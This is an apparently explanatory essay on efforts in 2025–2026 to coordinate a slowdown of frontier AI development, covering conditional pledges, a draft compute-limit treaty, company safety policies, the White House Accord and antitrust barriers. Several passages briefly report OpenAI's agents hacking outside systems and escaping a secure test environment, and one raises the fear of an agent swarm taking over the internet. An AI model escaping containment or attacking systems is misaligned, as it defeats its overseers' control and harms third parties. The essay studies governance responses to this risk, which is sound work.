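Forecasters at the AI Futures Project doubt that tests are ready for this role. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland writes that, given the current science of risk assessment, decisions to block a model will inevitably involve contested judgements. He thinks governments should be able to block models anyway, but he would rather slow AI by capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. An inspector can count chips without deciding whether a model is dangerous, but a cap that applies regardless of danger may slow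 harmless work and still allow a dangerous discovery.

### Pledges that bind only if rivals also pledge

A company that fears being left behind can promise to slow down on the condition that its rivals do too, as in an assurance contract. For example, Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a full pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

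Many treaties have a similar condition, called a minimum participation clause, which says that they take effect only when enough countries have ratified them. The clause works well in an assurance game, where the parties want to join and are only afraid of being alone. In a prisoner's dilemma it has the weakness described above. If the ten parties agreed that their treaty would take effect only when all had signed, the tenth could refuse and expect the other nine to go ahead without it.

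Amodei's condition is more believable than that, because someone who thinks pausing without China is worse than racing will keep racing if China refuses. But the condition also gives China a veto, and if "global" is taken literally, it could give one to every other country capable of frontier development.

Someone who expects the condition to fail can also make a conditional pledge without expecting to act on it. A week before Betz's report, Amodei had written that pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable", in a passage that Lifland quotes. The two statements are consistent, since he may dislike a pause but prefer a global one to a unilateral one. Yet China's leaders could reasonably wonder whether they were being offered a pause or refused one. They would learn more from a signed text that named the countries required, the work each would stop and the inspections each would accept.

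Europe's record with conditional offers is discouraging. In 1992, the European Community proposed a tax on carbon and energy if other rich countries adopted it. They refused, and it dropped the tax. Before Kyoto, European governments offered to cut emissions by 15 per cent if other rich countries did the same, but eventually agreed to 8 per cent. In 2007, the European Union promised a cut of 20 per cent regardless and 30 per cent if others matched it. Barrett doubted that this would change anyone's behaviour. The other countries would lose little by refusing, because they would get most of the benefit anyway.

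Lifland recommends that the United States stop AI research and development first, to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. A real pause is much better evidence of intent than a conditional promise, because the country that pauses gives up progress. But negotiators would have to work fast, because Chinese developers are only months behind and arms control talks usually take years.

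### A treaty with limits on computing power

MIRI's researchers have drafted the most detailed treaty of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how many arithmetic operations anyone may use to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
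|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | Allowed freely |

People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on the scale of the leading models. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the limit. The researchers chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

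Members would verify the limits by finding existing chips, tracking new ones and inspecting how people use them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors could detect a large secret training run far more easily than a new research idea.

New ideas let developers do more with the same computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run small enough to need no approval would match one that the treaty bans today. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) likewise concludes that capping computing power alone would not stop progress. The draft treaty therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable,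 and relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to detect such research.

A treaty led by two countries fits Barrett's theory, in which two patient parties can always sustain full cooperation if each can see what the other does. But the researchers estimated that if the United States and China stopped and nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Their treaty would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure, deny chips to outsiders and impose sanctions. As a last resort, members could act to disrupt a dangerous project. This resembles Montreal's mix of rewards and trade restrictions, but the threat of disruption is much less credible against a nuclear power.

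Critics object to the treaty's aim as well as its methods. Amodei argues that AI has great benefits, that it can be built safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would give up benefits and the American lead, but consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable. To the objection that monitoring chips and researchers could help authoritarian governments, they reply that a race could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That reply is weaker if the race would produce several competing AIs, or if governments kept their new surveillance powers after the treaty ended.

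How an agreement ends is also a problem. The AI Futures Project's plan, as Gan describes it, would have the two countries pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. A known end date gives each side a reason to break the agreement early, as in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times. MIRI's draft would instead last until researchers had a years-long record of solving safety problems, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might not wait that long. If leaders suspected that another country was secretly building superintelligence, they might abandon the treaty and build it themselves.

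## What AI developers have promised and done

Treaties to limit AI exist only as drafts, but AI companies have been making promises about safety since 2023. Nobody outside the companies can enforce most of these promises, so their record of keeping them is a fair test of how far rivals will restrain themselves when they don't have to.

### Promises made before 2026

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the Biden White House that they would test their models for dangers before release and share information about risks. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could use them to run the model. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, made similar promises that September, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*.

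In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies that had signed the commitments on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was just over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores for protecting weights may be too harsh, since a company has good reasons not to publish how it guards them. But a promise does little to reassure rivals if they can't check whether the company has kept it.

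At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. But each company chose its own levels and judged for itself whether its models had reached them.

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American government's AI Safety Institute on research and testing. The industry was less keen on rules that a court could enforce. According to AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, large parts of the industry fought SB 1047 that year, a California bill that would have made the largest developers document and review the safety of their most advanced models. The governor vetoed it.

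No company paused after the open letter of 2023 either, although tens of thousands of people signed it. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, attributes this to a lack of assurance, since no company could be confident that the others would follow. Amodei instead thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of powerful ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By that reasoning, Anthropic would have refused to pause even if it had trusted its rivals. The events of 2026 are a better test of whether a lack of assurance prevents a pause, because by then the heads of several companies said they wanted to slow down.

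### Safety policies that depend on rivals

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Later policies were less strict. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to stop regardless of what its rivals do. It now commits to a delay only if it is leading the race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant.

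Such clauses protect a careful company from losing ground alone, but they also make its safeguards depend on the least careful company. Suppose three companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of deciding to drop a safeguard in a given year. Each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping it if they ignore one another, but only a 73 per cent chance if all of them drop it as soon as one does. The clause may still deter a company from dropping a safeguard first, because it gains less if its rivals follow, but only if those rivals would notice.

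Felstead quotes a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic's research institute said the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wanted several well-resourced companies, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. They would have to agree on what would start the pause, what would end it and who would decide. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would only change which company was in front.

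### The July statement

The following month, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

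John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the statement because it would help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Without it, two companies in an assurance game may race even though both would rather pause, because each doubts that the other will. A public list of names removes some of this doubt, but not all of it, because most of the signatories do not decide how fast their companies develop AI.

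The companies disagreed about open-source AI. Days earlier, nearly every major technology company had signed a letter urging the Trump administration to protect it, according to The AI Daily Brief. Nvidia and Microsoft led the letter, and OpenAI joined after a short delay, but Anthropic did not sign. Open models complicate any plan to pace AI development because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

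### Nine hours in September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. in Washington on 12 September 2026, days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the dangers of AI. Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later, Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

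After the attacks by OpenAI's agents, Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Under his three-step plan, companies would let in outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states.

Public agreement among four rivals was new, but it committed none of them to a particular speed. Berkowitz pointed out that they had yet to show they meant the same thing by "slow". Musk's record is also a reason for caution. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and that same year he founded xAI, now SpaceXAI, to compete with OpenAI.

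Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, did not join the call. Nvidia's interests differ from those of the developers who buy its chips. If every developer slowed down equally, none would fall behind the others, but Nvidia might sell fewer chips.

#### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's most concrete proposal was for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the same access as its employees. They would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would check whether the company was following its own safety rules, report incidents, and help assess its training methods and finished products. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.

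Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November.

Evaluators would see internal work that is hidden from other outsiders. This could let one company believe that another has slowed down, although the evaluators wouldn't slow anything down themselves. They would have to be free to tell rivals or a regulator what they found. A company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave, and it is most likely to do so when it has something to hide. Amodei wants a law that would require every frontier developer to admit them.

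#### David Sacks's challenge

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, replied that the companies didn't need to wait for the government. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they didn't, their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself.

Sacks was right that a company could lawfully slow down by itself. But under his test, slowing down is much stronger evidence of sincerity than carrying on is of insincerity. Suppose a company that sincerely fears disaster has only a 20 per cent chance of slowing down alone, because it would lose ground to its rivals, and an insincere company has a 2 per cent chance. The odds that a company is sincere then rise tenfold if it slows down, but fall by less than a fifth if it doesn't.

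### The White House Accord

Trump rejected the calls for regulation and chose self-policing. On 29 September, the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as Trump prefers to call it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the accord asks for:

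| Layer | Task |
|---|---|
| Controls on the models | Monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, and keep them from hacking other systems |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from all of these people and make sure that problems are fixed |

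The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though it leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Huang said that trust and innovation were not in conflict. The accord sets no limit on speed, so Huang could sign it without changing his mind about a slowdown.

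On the same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, a company can fail to act on a danger that its own staff have spotted. The auditor and the board committee are meant to prevent this, but both operate within one company. A rival would learn little from their reports, so the accord does more to make each company careful than to help the companies trust each other.

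The American government also took a small step with China. Around a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced moves to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. A hotline helps when both governments want the same thing. If an AI agent escaped in one country and attacked computers in the other, both would want to establish quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. Neither has to give up any AI progress to use the hotline, so it is easy to agree on and of little use for pacing.

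### Why rivals may not simply agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds whatever the justification, typically including agreements to limit output. Felstead points out that a joint pause has this form, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

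The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves.

| Arrangement | Legal risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals may carry on |
| Each company hires the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Uncertain, because one company's failed test still limits another's output | A court may see through the separate contracts |
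| Companies sign a pausing agreement | High | A court may condemn it without considering safety |
| A law requires every company to pause | Very low | Congress has to pass it |

Firm commitments, inspections and penalties for defecting would make a pause more likely to hold, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an agreement.

A safety defence might fail even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI differently, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not customers. But a company would have to decide whether to slow down before it knew how a court would rule, and a plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can collect three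 times the damage. If a slowdown deprived 20 million subscribers of $2 worth of value a month for six months, the damage would be $240 million and the companies would owe $720 million.

#### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for AI services filed the first case within a week, on 18 September. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of all paying subscribers, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down when their leaders endorsed Amodei's essay, and that subscribers will get less for their money.

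The plaintiffs also cite the July statement as evidence that the companies began coordinating earlier, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They object to "collective restraint", which game theory suggests is necessary, but not to a company slowing down alone or asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

Three approving posts on social media probably don't amount to an agreement, since nobody promised a particular delay. But the lawsuit may discourage companies from being more specific. An assurance contract works best when each party states exactly what it will do and on what condition, and such a statement would give the plaintiffs much stronger evidence than "Dario is right".

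#### The request for a waiver

Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety. They were partly talking about different things. OpenAI can admit evaluators without anyone's permission, but it cannot negotiate a shared limit on the pace of development without legal risk. Even Amodei's waiver might not be enough for that, because it would allow companies to talk without necessarily allowing them to agree to slow down.

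Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Washington Monthly). Felstead also opposes a general exemption, but wants a narrow one with conditions to stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion.

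Regulators could act without Congress. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors in February 2026. An article in Lawfare suggests that the agencies announce that they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, told the inquiry that the agencies should mainly ask whether a collaboration is likely to harm consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. Joint safety research would probably pass that test, but a joint slowdown might not. Federal guidance also would not protect companies from lawsuits by private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.

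### What the companies did alone

Without an agreement, each company could still act alone. Anthropic delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest. Amodei said this would give the company time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay, and he was prepared to extend it.

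Anthropic also paused some launches, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. In a LessWrong discussion of the CEO's essay, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one commenter noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

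Another commenter wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and already planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages of training. A third thought someone inside the company would expose a fake pause. The new embedded evaluators could settle the question if they could see the company's original schedule and how it was using its chips.

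#### Six weeks or three days

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project reached a very different figure using their model of how AI progress speeds up as AI does more of the research. They estimated how much later certain capabilities would arrive under each measure, and Lifland reports the median delays.

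| Measure | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The model's median estimate was that the six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small mainly because it assumes that Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so the company can use improved methods when pretraining starts. The six-week delay also holds up one model once, whereas a waiting period would delay each new generation of models before it could help build the next.

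These are medians of wide ranges, and the figures for waiting periods rest on generous assumptions. For the longer period, the forecasters assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Amodei was describing what Anthropic might lose and Lifland what the world might gain, so they do not really contradict each other. A company can give up as much as six weeks of its lead and postpone the danger by less than a week, which is a poor trade for anyone acting alone. The estimate also leaves out the benefits Amodei was aiming for. If better security prevents the model's theft, the delay may have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same day.

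#### OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI

OpenAI also stopped training, but for a different reason. On 26 September, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a secure test environment again and that the company was pausing training for a second time. A company that stops to repair a dangerous fault is protecting itself as well as others, so the pauses are weak evidence of whether OpenAI would slow down as part of a joint plan.

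Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. OpenAI thereby gave up a chance to raise money from the public, though Basu noted that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. On the day executives signed the accord, OpenAI introduced products designed to make AI more persistent, capable and independent.

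Google and SpaceXAI expressed support through Hassabis's and Musk's replies and by signing the accord. Neither the replies nor the accord required either company to delay a model.

### Words, costly acts and binding rules

The steps that companies and governments have taken differ in what they cost and in what happens to a company that breaks its word.

| Step | Kind | Cost of keeping to it | Consequence of breaking it |
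|---|---|---|---|
| July statement and September replies | Words | None until someone acts on them | Loss of reputation |
| White House Accord | Mostly words | Auditors' fees and some loss of control | Loss of reputation |
| Embedded evaluators | Costly act | Outsiders see secrets and failures | Evaluators may report it |
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | Costly act | Lost time against close rivals | Staff or evaluators may expose it |
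| Reporting laws in California and New York | Binding rule | Regular disclosures | The state can seek a fine |

The binding rules cover disclosure but do not limit how fast companies can develop AI. The Sherman Act, the law most directly relevant to a joint slowdown, discourages one.

In his November essay, Amodei asks Congress to fill the gap with a law that has five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and government power to block dangerous models. The speed limit would start as a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the one Anthropic is trying. As a legal requirement, it would also avoid most of the antitrust problem.

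### Whether a slowdown serves the companies

Companies can profit from slowing down together even if it makes nobody safer. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion on a new model every year, mainly to take customers from each other. If they agree to each release one every two years instead, each saves an average of $5 billion a year and keeps its customers, who wait longer for better models. The same agreement could be a safety measure or a cartel, depending on whether the companies use the extra time to reduce the danger.

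Regulation can also protect large companies from small ones. A $50 million safety test is a minor expense for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but takes half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* similarly argues that Amodei's proposals would restrict open-source rivals. It compares the proposals to an approval process that a drug company designs to be too expensive for makers of generic drugs.

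The companies also had a political motive to endorse restraint. In September, members of Congress were demanding action before the midterm elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggested that endorsing restraint might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others.

The details of each company's requests are better evidence than their timing. In mid-2026, OpenAI published a proposal for federal regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal described preemption, which stops states from making their own rules, much more fully than how anyone would measure risks or who would assess them. Under such a law, companies could escape state regulation well before the federal system was working.

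Amodei asks for less protection. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have obeyed the new rules. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him on both points, though he considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. A company that wanted only to shield itself would be unlikely to ask for either. But Amodei also supports bills to restrict China's access to chips, which would hold back some of Anthropic's closest competitors and so give it some commercial advantage.

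A proposal can be good even if it serves the interests of the company making it. Hawley's fear of collusion is a reason to have outsiders check how the companies use any permission to cooperate, and Amodei's evaluators could do some of this checking. Limits that bind the leading companies at least as tightly as their smaller rivals would greatly weaken the accusation of regulatory capture. The proposed waiting period comes close to meeting that standard, because it would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities than earlier ones, and Anthropic would often be among the first companies to wait.
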